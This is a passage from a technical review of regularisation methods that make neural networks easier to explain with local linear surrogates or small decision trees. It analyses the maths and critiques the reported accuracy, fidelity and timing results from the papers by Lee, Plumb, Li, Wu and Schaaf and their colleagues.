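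Theorem 2 of Lee and colleagues describes the solution for linear surrogates. It assumes that the predictor is unconstrained, that both the prediction loss and the disagreement are squared errors, and that the neighbourhoods together cover the training inputs. For simplicity, it also assumes that every neighbourhood has the same number of points, $m$, and that if one input is in another's neighbourhood, the second is also in the first's.

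Because the predictor is unconstrained, each output $f(x_i)$ can be treated as a separate number. Under the symmetric penalty, the terms that contain it are

$$\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{x_j\in B_i}\big(f(x_i)-\hat g_j(x_i)\big)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f(x_i)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,y_i+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x_j\in B_i}\hat g_j(x_i)$$

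The prediction is a weighted average of the label and the mean of what the $m$ surrogates covering that input predict. With λ = 1 the two have equal weight, and with λ = 3 the label's weight falls to a quarter. The asymmetric version gives the same formula with one surrogate in place of the mean:

$$f(x_i)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,y_i+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\hat g_i(x_i)$$

The surrogates are fitted to the predictor's outputs, so each prediction depends indirectly on the labels of other cases. With constant surrogates, for example, $\hat g_i$ is the average output in the neighbourhood. Each prediction is then a weighted sum of its own label, the average of nearby labels, the average of those averages and so on, where each weight is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ times the previous one.

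One example is a long series in which every label is 0 except for a single 1, with λ = 1 and neighbourhoods of a point and its two immediate neighbours. The asymmetric penalty lowers the prediction at the 1 to 0.65 and raises the predictions one and two steps away to 0.14 and 0.03. The symmetric penalty gives 0.63, 0.10 and 0.06. It spreads the label further because it averages over several neighbourhoods, each of which extends beyond the point's own.

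With linear surrogates, the penalty shrinks only the part of the function that the surrogate cannot reproduce, so it does not flatten the predictor in this way. Plumb and colleagues point out that a linear function with large coefficients has almost no disagreement with its surrogate, although a penalty on how fast its outputs change would be very large.

### An example with five points

Suppose five training inputs share one neighbourhood, the surrogate is a constant and λ = 1. There is then only one surrogate, equal to the average of the five outputs. Averaging the formula over the five points shows that this must equal the average label $\bar y$, so

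$$f(x_i)=\tfrac12\,y_i+\tfrac12\,\bar y$$

Let each label be a true value plus independent noise with variance 1. Without the penalty, an unconstrained predictor reproduces the labels, noise included, so its expected squared error from the true values is 1.

With the penalty, the prediction contains half of the point's own noise and half of the group's average noise. Together these have variance $\tfrac14(1+\tfrac25+\tfrac15)=0.4$. The prediction also moves halfway from the true value towards the group's average true value, which adds a quarter of the squared distance between them. If $V$ is the variance of the five true values, then

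$$\text{expected squared error}=0.4+0.25\,V$$

In learning theory terms, the penalty has lowered estimation error from 1 to 0.4 and raised approximation error from 0 to $0.25V$. If the true values are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, $V$ is 0.4 and the total error is 0.5, half of what it was without the penalty. If they are 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, $V$ is 4 and the total error rises to 1.4. The penalty reduces total error when $V$ is below 2.4 and increases it when $V$ is above 2.4.

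On a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of group, the average error would be 0.95. An analyst who looked only at that average would report a small improvement in accuracy, even though the error had risen by 40% for half of the inputs.

Other values of λ give different results:

| λ | Error when V = 0.4 | Error when V = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
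| 2 | 0.47 | 2.07 |
| Very large | 0.60 | 4.20 |

The best λ here is $0.8/V$, which is 2 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. A weak enough penalty therefore helps even when the true values vary a lot, but the benefit is small and the range of safe λ values is narrow. Since one λ normally applies to the whole dataset, it will be too small for some neighbourhoods and too large for others.

The amount of noise matters as much as $V$. The break-even point is 2.4 times the noise variance, so if that variance were 0.1 instead of 1, a penalty with λ = 1 would increase the error in both groups.

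The penalty's effect on error depends on how far the true values are from the surrogate family, not on how much they vary. Suppose the five inputs are evenly spaced and the surrogate is a straight line instead of a constant. The line has two coefficients and follows more of the noise, so the noise part of the error rises from 0.4 to 0.55. But both sets of true values lie close to a straight line, with an average squared distance of only 0.08, so the error is 0.57 for both groups. For the second group, the penalty now reduces the error by 43%, whereas with the constant surrogate it increased the error by 40%.

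### How a hard limit differs

Theorem 3 of Lee and colleagues covers the hard limit under the same assumptions. The optimal prediction equals the label whenever the label lies within an allowed interval, and otherwise equals the nearest end of that interval:

$$f(x_i)=\begin{cases}\alpha_i & \text{if } y_i<\alpha_i\\ \beta_i & \text{if } y_i>\beta_i\\ y_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The interval depends on the other points. Each neighbourhood allows a total squared disagreement of $m\tau$. In the neighbourhood of $x_j$, the disagreement at all the other points leaves $x_i$ a margin of

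$$r_{ij}=\sqrt{m\tau-\sum_{x_k\in B_j,\,k\ne i}\big(f(x_k)-\hat g_j(x_k)\big)^2}$$

The prediction must be within $r_{ij}$ of $\hat g_j(x_i)$ for every neighbourhood that contains $x_i$. So $\alpha_i$ is the largest of the lower bounds, $\hat g_j(x_i)-r_{ij}$, and $\beta_i$ is the smallest of the upper bounds, $\hat g_j(x_i)+r_{ij}$.

This example again uses five points with a constant surrogate, with $\tau$ set to 1. If the labels are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, their variance is 0.4, which is under the limit, so the predictor reproduces them exactly. A penalty with λ = 1 would give 9.5, 10, 10, 10 and 10.5. If the labels are 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, their variance is 4, which is over the limit. The closest permitted outputs are then 8.5, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11.5, the same as the penalty gives.

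The hard limit therefore behaves like a penalty with a separate λ for each neighbourhood, which is zero where the labels already comply and as large as necessary elsewhere. This is often the opposite of the most accurate choice. In the earlier calculation, the best λ was large where the true values were nearly constant and small where they varied. The hard limit leaves noise untouched where the true values are nearly constant and removes real variation where they vary. This may help explain why the hard limit reduced accuracy far more than the symmetric penalty did when Lee and colleagues predicted the toxicity of molecules, although that experiment used trees and other measures of error, so the theorems do not strictly apply to it.

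### From training points to new cases

The most important limit on these results is the assumption that the predictor is unconstrained. A network's outputs all depend on the same weights, so training cannot set each one separately, and the network may be unable to produce the weighted averages in Theorem 2. The assumption also means that the unregularised model memorises the training labels exactly, including their noise. A real network may already have smoothed away some of that noise because of its architecture or early stopping, and would then gain less from the penalty than the five-point example suggests.

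An unconstrained predictor also has no defined behaviour between the training inputs, so the theorems do not cover new cases. Plumb and colleagues compute their penalty at randomly drawn inputs, which almost never coincide with the training cases. An unconstrained predictor could therefore reproduce every label exactly, output a constant everywhere else, and incur no penalty. The penalty can affect predictions for the training cases only because a trained network does not normally form isolated spikes at those inputs.

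A neighbourhood may not determine a unique linear surrogate, for example when two features always change together, and several equilibria are then possible. Lee and colleagues avoid this by fitting the surrogates with ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the size of the coefficients and makes the best surrogate unique.

In the 2019 workshop version of their paper, Plumb and colleagues try to show that good fidelity around the training cases carries over to new ones. Let $r(f,x)$ be the expected squared gap between the predictor and its best linear surrogate around $x$. If the variance of the predictor's outputs within every neighbourhood is at most $C$, then $r$ lies between 0 and $C$. With $n$ training cases, their proposition states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

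$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(f,x)\big]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r(f,x_i)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $C=1$, 1,000 training cases and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.039. The proof is a short sketch based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. The inequality applies to a predictor chosen without looking at the sample, but here training has minimised the prediction loss and the penalty on the same cases, so the average on the right may be too optimistic. The proposition does not appear in the version published in 2020, where Plumb and colleagues measure fidelity directly on test data.

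Even if the proposition held for trained networks, it would apply only to agreement with the surrogate, which a model can achieve by outputting a constant. Plumb and colleagues prove nothing about prediction error, and they base their claim that the penalty slightly improves accuracy on experiments.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, connect the two. They measure fidelity in a slightly different way, by checking how well the surrogates built for nearby points predict the network's output at a real input. They call this *mirrored neighbourhood fidelity*, and lower values are better. Their main theorem limits a network's mean squared error on new cases to the sum of four terms:

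- four times its error on the training cases
- twice the mirrored fidelity on new cases
- four times the mirrored fidelity on the training cases
- a complexity term that depends on the surrogate family and on how much the neighbourhoods overlap

The complexity term depends on the simple surrogates and not on the size of the network, which avoids the main weakness of bounds based on a network's own capacity. But the term grows as neighbourhoods shrink and overlap less. If they do not overlap, the term no longer falls as the training data grow, and the bound becomes trivial. Wide neighbourhoods keep the term small but make it harder for the surrogates to fit the network. The guarantee is therefore best for a network that simple functions can match over wide neighbourhoods.

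Li and colleagues tested whether a useful middle range exists on several small tabular datasets. At some neighbourhood widths, the overlap factor grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$, where $m$ is now the number of training cases, and fidelity did not worsen sharply. Ignoring logarithms, the complexity term would then shrink as $m^{-0.3}$, so halving it would take about ten times as much data. Li and colleagues expect practical neighbourhoods in high-dimensional data such as images to have almost no overlap.

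The theorem does not prove that a penalty improves accuracy. Its error bound multiplies the training error by four, so a network with a training error of 0.1 and perfect fidelity could still have an error of 0.4 or more on new cases. The penalty may also raise the training error while improving fidelity.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on fidelity for new cases. The bound holds when the predictor is trained on separate data from its surrogates, a condition missing from the workshop proposition. If the same cases train both, the bound needs an extra term for the complexity of the predictor's class. It also applies only to the average over inputs, so the surrogate for any one patient could still be poor.

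## Experiments with networks trained to resemble small decision trees

The weighted-average formulas for local surrogates assume squared errors and linear functions, so they do not apply to a penalty on the size of a decision tree. The evidence about that penalty's effect on accuracy comes from experiments instead. *Beyond Sparsity* introduced the method, tree regularisation, and tested it mainly on sequences such as hourly hospital records. Wu and colleagues repeated those results in a longer 2021 journal paper and added separate trees for different groups of inputs.

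Training a network to resemble a small decision tree showed a clear advantage over L1 and L2 penalties when the network had to be simple enough for a small tree to describe. The advantage over using no penalty was much weaker and appeared mainly where the unregularised network was overfitted, and a smaller unregularised network often did better still.

### How tree regularisation works

To compute the penalty for the network's current weights, the algorithm runs the training inputs through the network, rounds each output to yes or no, and fits a decision tree to these answers. In most of the experiments, it then prunes branches that do not help on held-out data. The algorithm then computes the tree's average path length, which is the mean number of splits an input passes through. Wu and colleagues chose this measure over the total number of splits because a tree with many splits may still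 need only a few of them to classify most inputs. If 90% of patients are classified after one split and the rest after four, the average path length is 1.3, regardless of the total number of splits in the tree.

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the penalty changes when that weight changes slightly. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every rounded output the same, so the tree stays the same. Occasionally the change flips an output and the path length jumps. The penalty's slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

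The solution is a *path-length estimator*, a second, much smaller network. It takes the predictor's entire list of weights as its input and predicts the average path length. If $W_j$ is one setting of the predictor's weights and $\Omega(W_j)$ is the true average path length, found by fitting a tree, the estimator's own weights $\xi$ minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(W_j)-\hat\Omega(W_j;\xi)\big)^2+\epsilon\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

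The last term keeps $\xi$ small. The estimate $\hat\Omega$ changes smoothly with the predictor's weights, so it has a usable gradient. The predictor then trains on its prediction loss plus $\lambda\hat\Omega(W)$.

The estimator learns from the predictor's recent weight settings, about 100 at a time on the real datasets. This is very few, given that the largest sepsis network has 41,400 weights, so the researchers add random weight settings and the weights of unregularised networks trained from other starting points. They also discard old examples and retrain the estimator every 25 epochs (passes through the training data). An inaccurate estimator can push the predictor towards weights that only appear simple. A measured loss of accuracy may then reflect a failure of training, and a network that is both accurate and simple might still exist.

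The tree only has to approximate the network. In advance, the researchers set a minimum number of cases per leaf, 1,000 hourly records for sepsis and 5,000 time steps for speech, so the tree cannot make a separate leaf for every exception. How closely the tree matches the network can vary from one network to another.

### Two tasks with a known answer

The first test used 500 random points in a square. A point was positive if it lay above the parabola $y=5(x-0.5)^2+0.4$, and the researchers then flipped 10% of the labels near the curve. They gave the network far more units than the task needed, so that it would overfit, and trained it with many strengths of the tree, L1 and L2 penalties. When the surrogate tree averaged fewer than five splits, networks trained with the tree penalty had a higher test AUC than those trained with L1 or L2.

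The shapes of the boundaries explain the difference. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the boundary into a straight line, which fits a parabola badly. A tree also needs many splits to represent a slanted line, because each split uses one feature and the tree has to approximate the slope with a staircase. The tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical segments, a boxy version of the parabola that a tree can represent with few splits.

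This way of comparing penalties favours the tree penalty because it treats networks as equally simple when their trees have the same average path length, which is the quantity the tree penalty minimises. L1 and L2 could shorten trees only as a side effect.

The second task used 100 synthetic sequences of 50 time steps, with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. Seven features came from a process that moves between five hidden states, and the other seven were noise. The correct answer was yes whenever the process was in its first state and the first feature was on. The predictor was a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. In the tables of *Beyond Sparsity*, the number of "states" is the length of that list.

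With λ at 1,000, the surrogate tree had three splits and predicted yes if the first and fourth features were on and the fifth was off. This partly recovers the true rule, because the fourth feature can be on only in the first two hidden states and the fifth is never on in the first state. But the fourth feature is off half the time even in the first state, and the tree then wrongly predicts no.

The tree makes this mistake because it uses only the features of the current step, whereas the GRU can use earlier steps to work out the hidden state. No tree of this kind can match a network that relies on its memory, however many splits it has. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using the past, which could reduce accuracy on tasks where history matters. For the same reason, a standalone tree trained on single time steps is a weak competitor for a GRU.

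### Sepsis, HIV and speech

The sepsis data cover 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 vital signs and laboratory results for each hour. One network predicts five yes-or-no outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for mechanical ventilation. The HIV data follow 53,236 patients at intervals of four to six months and have 15 outcomes, such as whether a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell to a dangerous level. The TIMIT speech data contain 6,303 recorded sentences. The task is to recognise stop consonants such as "b" and "g", which briefly block the flow of air.

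*Beyond Sparsity* and the journal article by Wu and colleagues both give the sepsis split as 7,070 patients for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing. These add up to 9,133, which is 2,653 short of the total of 11,786. If everyone outside the training and validation sets was in the test set, it contained 2,947 patients, a quarter of the total, so the printed 294 is probably missing its last digit.

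The size of the test set matters when judging small changes in AUC. If a fifth of the patients died and each patient counted once, the standard error of an AUC near 0.73 would be about 0.04 with 294 test patients and 0.013 with 2,947. Comparisons between two networks on the same patients are somewhat more precise.

At equal path length, *Beyond Sparsity* reports the following leads for the tree penalty over L1 and L2:

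| Task | Average path length | Lead in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, poor adherence to medication | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |

In the journal article, Wu and colleagues report the lead as 0.05 to 0.15 for both sepsis and speech, at path lengths of 20 to 30. That range of path lengths cannot apply to every sepsis outcome, because the axis of their ventilation plot is marked only up to 12.5. They also trained standalone decision trees of various sizes, which were less accurate than the penalised networks at the same path length.

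### Comparison with the unregularised network

None of these leads over L1 and L2 shows whether the penalty reduces accuracy. The supplement to *Beyond Sparsity* has the figures needed to check this. The table below gives test AUC, with average path length in brackets. For sepsis and HIV, the path length is summed over several outcomes.

| Task | Large network, no penalty | Same network, best λ | Best GRU of any size, no penalty |
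|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences | 0.934 (37) | 0.948 (27) | 0.950 (29) |
| Sepsis, death in hospital | 0.733 (94) | 0.736 (61) | 0.760 (73) |
| Sepsis, ventilation | 0.878 (94) | 0.881 (61) | 0.893 (73) |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 0.698 (67) | 0.741 (69) | 0.712 (65) |
| HIV, therapy success | 0.724 (67) | 0.711 (76) | 0.749 (65) |
| Speech | 0.962 (69) | 0.952 (66) | 0.962 (69) |

The penalised network scored higher than the same network without a penalty in four of the six rows, but it beat the best unpenalised GRU in only one. The third column makes the penalty look slightly better than it is, because it shows the result for whichever λ gave the highest test score.

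The sepsis gains are too small to be convincing. For death in hospital, the AUC was 0.712 with λ at 20, 0.736 with λ at 70 and 0.721 with λ at 300. This rise and fall is probably chance variation between training runs, and both changes are several times larger than the 0.0035 gain over the unregularised network. The supplement gives no repeated runs or error bars for these scores.

Overfitting explains much of the pattern. Without a penalty, the AUC for death in hospital rose to 0.760 as the GRU grew to 30 states, then fell to 0.733 at 100 states. A penalty on the 100-state network recovered a little of that loss, but using 30 states would have avoided it. On speech, the unregularised networks kept improving up to the largest size tested, 75 states, so there was little overfitting for the penalty to correct. Every value of λ reduced accuracy there, and even the weakest lowered the AUC by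 0.010 while shortening the average path by less than three splits. The speech test set has about a million time steps, so this loss is less likely to be due to chance than the sepsis gains are.

The CD4 result is the best evidence in these tables that accuracy and simplicity can improve together. With λ at 300, the path length fell from 67 to 54 and the AUC was 0.726, still above that of every unpenalised GRU. But the same network also predicts the other HIV outcomes, and its AUC for therapy success fell by 0.049, so an analyst who cared about both outcomes would have to weigh the gain against the loss.

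### A smaller network as the alternative

Reducing the number of states also makes a network easier for a tree to describe. The plots in *Beyond Sparsity* don't show this option, but the supplementary tables do. On sepsis, a 100-state network with λ at 2,000 had a path length of 48 and AUCs of 0.723 for death in hospital and 0.834 for ventilation. An unpenalised network with five states had a path length of 45 and AUCs of 0.736 and 0.880. It was also more accurate on the other three outcomes.

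The same is true for speech at moderate path lengths. A 75-state network with λ at 10 scored 0.929 with an average of 47 splits, while an unpenalised five-state network scored 0.945 with 49. On HIV, the 100-state network with λ at 300 was more accurate than an unpenalised 25-state network on CD4 count and death, but less accurate on therapy success and adherence.

Small networks cannot produce the shortest trees, however. Even the one-state speech network needs 43 splits on average. Shorter paths require a penalty or a different kind of model, and the two tasks differ in how well these options work. On speech, a penalty of λ = 500 reduced the path to 28 splits with an AUC of 0.900, which is 0.062 below the unregularised network. This was still clearly better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, which scored 0.775, and a standalone tree with an average of 59 splits,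 which scored 0.867.

On the sepsis data, setting λ to 5,000 reduced the total path length to 26, or about five splits per outcome. The AUC fell to 0.655 for death in hospital and 0.675 for ventilation. Logistic regression scored 0.698 and 0.824, and the trees fitted to its predictions had a total path length of 32. The penalised network's lead over L1 and L2 in this range therefore has little practical value, because logistic regression is much simpler and more accurate than all three. With λ at 8,000, the penalised network did little better than chance on every sepsis outcome.

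### Adding a penalised network to a simpler model

*Beyond Sparsity* also tests a hybrid of a GRU and a hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model assigns each time step to one of a limited number of states and predicts from that state, and the GRU corrects its errors. The penalty applies only to the GRU. As λ grows, the hybrid's predictions approach those of the hidden Markov model instead of a constant, so strong penalties reduce accuracy less.

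On sepsis, a hybrid with 50 hidden Markov states and a 50-state GRU had a total path length of 102 without a penalty and 28 with λ at 7,000. With the penalty, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.881 for ventilation and from 0.741 to 0.731 for death in hospital, but rose from 0.737 to 0.748 for death within 90 days. It fell by about 0.017 for each of the two outcomes concerning vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. These losses are small given how much the path length fell. However, the path length covers only the GRU's contribution, so a person following the whole prediction would also have to understand the 50 hidden Markov states.

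The hybrid's HIV results seem to contain a copying error. Five consecutive AUCs for low CD4 count are identical to the sepsis ventilation results at the same values of λ, and two unrelated medical tasks are very unlikely to match in this way. The apparent rise in AUC for low CD4 count, from 0.792 without a penalty to as high as 0.891 with one, is therefore not reliable evidence for the penalty.

### Fidelity and training time

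Wu and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same yes-or-no prediction. The networks in this table had 20 states for the synthetic task and 50 for the other tasks.

| Task | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences | 0.88 |
| Sepsis, death in hospital | 0.81 |
| Sepsis, death within 90 days | 0.88 |
| Sepsis, ventilation | 0.90 |
| Sepsis, median vasopressor dose | 0.92 |
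| Sepsis, maximum vasopressor dose | 0.93 |
| HIV, low CD4 count | 0.84 |
| HIV, therapy success | 0.88 |
| HIV, death | 0.93 |
| HIV, poor adherence | 0.90 |
| HIV, onset of AIDS | 0.93 |
| Speech | 0.85 |

The lowest figure means that the tree's prediction of death in hospital differs from the network's in nearly one case in five. Wu and colleagues do not aim for perfect fidelity, because they want the network to handle difficult cases that a small tree would get wrong.

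A tree can also score high on fidelity because the network nearly always makes the same prediction for an outcome. The trees that Wu and colleagues print for a 100-state sepsis network include the number of training hours with each prediction. For maximum vasopressor dose, the network gave the same answer in 99,243 of 100,852 hours, so a tree with no splits would have agreed with it 98% of the time. Such a tree would have agreed 94% of the time for death within 90 days, 85% for ventilation and 65% for death in hospital. These figures are not directly comparable with the fidelity table, which covers smaller networks and test data. But a fidelity of 0.93 could be very weak evidence that the tree captures what makes the network change its answer.

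The table also lacks the fidelity of trees fitted to unregularised networks. Without that baseline, the effect of the penalty on fidelity is unknown.

Training takes longer with the tree penalty, mostly because of the path-length estimator. On speech, an epoch that includes retraining the estimator takes 3,977 seconds, compared with 2,117 for the same GRU without the penalty. Since the estimator is retrained only once every 25 epochs, the average epoch takes 2,191 seconds, an increase of about 4%. On sepsis, an epoch with retraining takes 2,015 seconds, about 2.5 times the 822 seconds without the penalty. These timings are for ten-state networks on a single ordinary processor.

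### One tree for each region

A single tree must use some of its splits to separate kinds of case before applying the right rule to each. Averaging the number of splits over all inputs can also hide a group that needs many. If 95% of patients pass through two splits and 5% pass through twelve, the average is only 2.5. The network may even lower its penalty by giving everyone in one group the same prediction. Wu and colleagues warn that if a clinician divides patients by severity of illness, a global penalty can ignore a whole group.

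In their regional version, each region has its own tree but all the regions share one network, and the penalty is the path length of the most complex region:

$$R(f)=\max_{r}\;\Omega_r(f)$$

Penalising the sum of the regional path lengths, rather than the maximum, would be equivalent to penalising one global tree that first splits by region. In a two-region example, Wu and colleagues found that using the sum made one region collapse to a single prediction. Using the maximum avoids this because shortening the simpler tree does not lower the penalty.

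The maximum is awkward for gradient descent because the most complex region can change from one step to the next. The researchers use SparseMax instead, a function that turns the path lengths into weights that add up to one and sets many of them to exactly zero. For path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Training then simplifies the first two regions, with more emphasis on the first, and leaves the third alone. A path that is longer than all the others by at least one split gets all the weight.

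Each region needs its own path-length estimator, and the estimators were inaccurate at first. Wu and colleagues trained them on additional weight settings, made by blending recent ones, which reduced the average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. Standard tree-fitting software also makes random choices, so the same network could produce trees with different path lengths. Making those choices deterministic reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.024 in a separate comparison. Pruning and a low learning rate were also necessary. Without these measures, training on a synthetic example with 25 regions gave poor or trivial boundaries.

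### Five rectangles

Wu and colleagues compared regional and global penalties on a pattern they built from five adjoining rectangles, the first three slightly lower than the last two. They trained on 250 points, with 5% of the labels flipped, and tested on a dense grid with no flipped labels. The path lengths in the table are averages over the five regions.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Average path length |
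|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| L2 penalty | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| One global tree | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum of path lengths | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, most complex region | 0.931 | 8.2 |

Here the regional penalty improved accuracy by ten percentage points and more than halved the path length. The conditions were ideal for it because the training set was small and noisy, the true pattern was simple within each region, and the researchers supplied the exact boundaries between regions. The unregularised network had to learn the boundaries and the simplicity of the pattern from the data. Testing an unregularised network given the region number as an extra input would have shown how much of the gain came from knowing the boundaries.

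The global tree did poorly mostly because training failed. A single tree could describe the true pattern with at most three splits on any path, one to separate the low rectangles from the high ones and two for the lower and upper edges. So an accurate network with a very short global tree exists, but training with the global penalty did not find it. As λ increased, the network collapsed to a single straight boundary. Wu and colleagues note that very careful tuning might find the right solution.

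### Regional trees on real data

The researchers then ran experiments on four public datasets of 4,898 to 48,842 rows: responses to a bank's marketing, signals from a simulated gamma-ray telescope, census records of income, and ratings of Portuguese wine. They defined regions by automatically grouping similar inputs into five clusters, rather than by asking experts. They trained a six-layer network three times at each of 20 values of λ and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

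The regional penalty had better test results on all four datasets than the unregularised network, the global penalty and the L2 penalty. Its lead over the global penalty was clearest at short path lengths, such as three to six splits on the bank data. With a very strong penalty, the network performed about as well as a set of standalone trees, one for each region.

The win over the unregularised network is weak evidence because the researchers deliberately let that network overfit. They trained for 500 epochs without early stopping, the usual practice of ending training when validation performance gets worse, in order "to preserve overfitting effects". They attribute its poor results to overfitting, so early stopping alone might have closed much of the gap. The comparison with the global penalty is fairer, since both kinds of network were trained under the same conditions.

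For the intensive-care data, doctors suggested defining regions either by three ranges of an organ-failure score or by the five types of unit in which patients were treated. The networks predicted treatments such as ventilation and sedation. For the HIV data, the regions were four ranges of the CD4 count at the start of treatment. On both datasets, the regional penalty gave the most accurate networks at low path lengths. The global penalty often left the intensive-care networks almost as complex as with no penalty, or made them inaccurate without making them simple.

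Wu and colleagues present these medical results as plots, and their claims concern accuracy at a given path length. They do not show that a network trained with the regional penalty beats a well-tuned network without one. Using regions raised accuracy at a given path length but did not clearly improve fidelity, which was between 0.88 and 0.91 across the benchmark and medical datasets, about the same as for global trees.

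The additional trees increase training time only moderately. On sepsis, an epoch took 5.9 seconds with a global tree and 6.6 with five regional trees, compared with 2.4 under an L2 penalty. Each update of the path-length estimators added about 21 seconds for the global tree and 40 for the regional ones.

### A penalty that does not need a tree

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, try to get the same effect without fitting trees during training. Their penalty depends only on the network's weights:

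$$R(f)=\lambda_1\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_1+\lambda_{\text{orth}}\sum_l\lVert W_l^{\top}W_l-I\rVert_1$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, with one column per unit, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of all entries. The first term pushes weights towards zero, so that a unit responds to few inputs and its boundary runs parallel to an axis, like a split in a tree. The second term keeps the units from all responding to the same inputs.

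For example, take two units that read a patient's age and number of earlier admissions. If one has weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the first sum is 2 and the second is 0. If both have weights (1, 0), the first sum is still 2, but the second rises to 2 because the units duplicate each other. If they have weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the second sum is almost 0, but the first rises to about 2.8 because both units mix the two inputs.

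This penalty relies on the assumption that networks with such weights are easy for a tree to approximate. It never measures how well a tree fits, so it is not strictly an agreement penalty. Its advantage is that gradient descent can use it directly, without an estimator.

Schaaf and colleagues compared L1-orthogonal regularisation with L1, orthogonal and tree regularisation on the parabola task and seven real datasets of 150 to 100,000 rows. They could report results for tree regularisation on only three of the eight tasks. On the others, increasing the penalty strength λ did not reliably shorten the trees, which they think may be due to the many adjustable settings in the two networks. They used the original method from *Beyond Sparsity*, without the later measures to make the estimators more accurate. But Wu and colleagues also found that a global tree penalty rarely produced simple, accurate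 networks on their benchmark data, so the difficulty is probably not specific to one implementation.

Where tree regularisation did work, it was about 30 to 70 times slower than the L1-orthogonal penalty across the three datasets. It took 2,842 seconds compared with 43 on the parabola, and 471 seconds compared with 6 on a breast cancer dataset. The increase reported for speech was small, but the networks here were tiny and quick to train, so fitting trees and training the estimator would account for most of the time.

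On the parabola, tree regularisation was the only method to combine high accuracy with a short path. The L1-orthogonal penalty did poorly there, perhaps because two features leave few combinations to choose from. On the real datasets, the L1-orthogonal penalty generally gave the best accuracy at a given path length, though its lead was small on the iris and breast cancer data.

To measure fidelity, Schaaf and colleagues chose the network with the shortest tree among those that matched the AUC of an unregularised network. With the L1-orthogonal penalty, they found such a network for all eight datasets, so some simplification was possible without a measurable loss of AUC. They searched a wide range of penalty strengths, which makes a match by chance more likely on the smallest datasets.

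They also provide the baseline missing from the fidelity table above. On data about hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, fidelity rose from 0.81 without a penalty to 0.92 with the L1-orthogonal penalty. On *Titanic* passenger data, it rose from 0.89 to 0.94. On the other six datasets, it changed by between −0.01 and +0.04, and several unregularised networks already had a fidelity of 0.93 or more. On such data, a high fidelity score alone is not evidence that the penalty worked.

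Very strong penalties pushed fidelity close to 1.00, but largely because they left the networks with very simple behaviour. On the census income data, trees averaging 39 splits had a fidelity of 0.95, and trees averaging 1.7 splits had a fidelity of 1.00. On a dataset of mushrooms, the smallest tree predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous only from whether it had an odour, and the network it described had an AUC of only 0.88.

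The two methods also differed in how much the trees changed between training runs. With strong tree regularisation on the synthetic sequences, seven of ten runs produced a tree with the same structure, while weak regularisation gave many different trees. Schaaf and colleagues found that stronger L1-orthogonal regularisation tended to make the trees less consistent. They trained ten networks with each setting and measured the share of test cases on which all ten trees agreed. On the *Titanic* data, this share was 100% with a weak penalty and 70% with the strongest. On the diabetes data, it was as low as 59% at a medium strength, even though each tree had a fidelity of 0.98 to its own network.

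## Experiments with local linear surrogates on tabular data

A linear surrogate changes smoothly as the predictor's outputs change, so gradient descent can use its penalty directly, without the path-length estimator that tree regularisation needs. Plumb and colleagues tested their version of this penalty, ExpO ("Explanation-based Optimization"), on eight tabular datasets. It made the networks much easier to approximate with local linear functions and mostly left accuracy about the same. Accuracy improved slightly on some datasets, but on several of those an L1 or L2 penalty gave nearly the same improvement.

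### How ExpO computes the penalty

For a training case $x$ with $d$ features, ExpO draws $m$ random inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ by adding noise to every feature, fits a linear function with coefficients $\beta$ to the network's outputs there, and penalises the average squared gap:

$$R(f,x)=\min_{\beta}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(x'_j)-\beta^{\top}x'_j\big)^2$$

Suppose a network estimates house prices, and three draws differ only in the number of rooms, which is five, six or seven. If the network's outputs are 20, 26 and 26, the best straight line gives 21, 24 and 27. The squared gaps are 1, 4 and 1, so the penalty, which is their mean, is 2. Gradient descent would then lower the middle output and raise the other two, unless the prediction loss counteracted these changes.

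Each training case takes on the order of $d^3+d^2m$ operations, in addition to running the network on the $m$ draws. The largest number of features in these experiments is 102, which makes $d^3$ about a million. A conference reviewer of Plumb and colleagues' paper objected that this much computation rules out data with many features, where people most need explanations.

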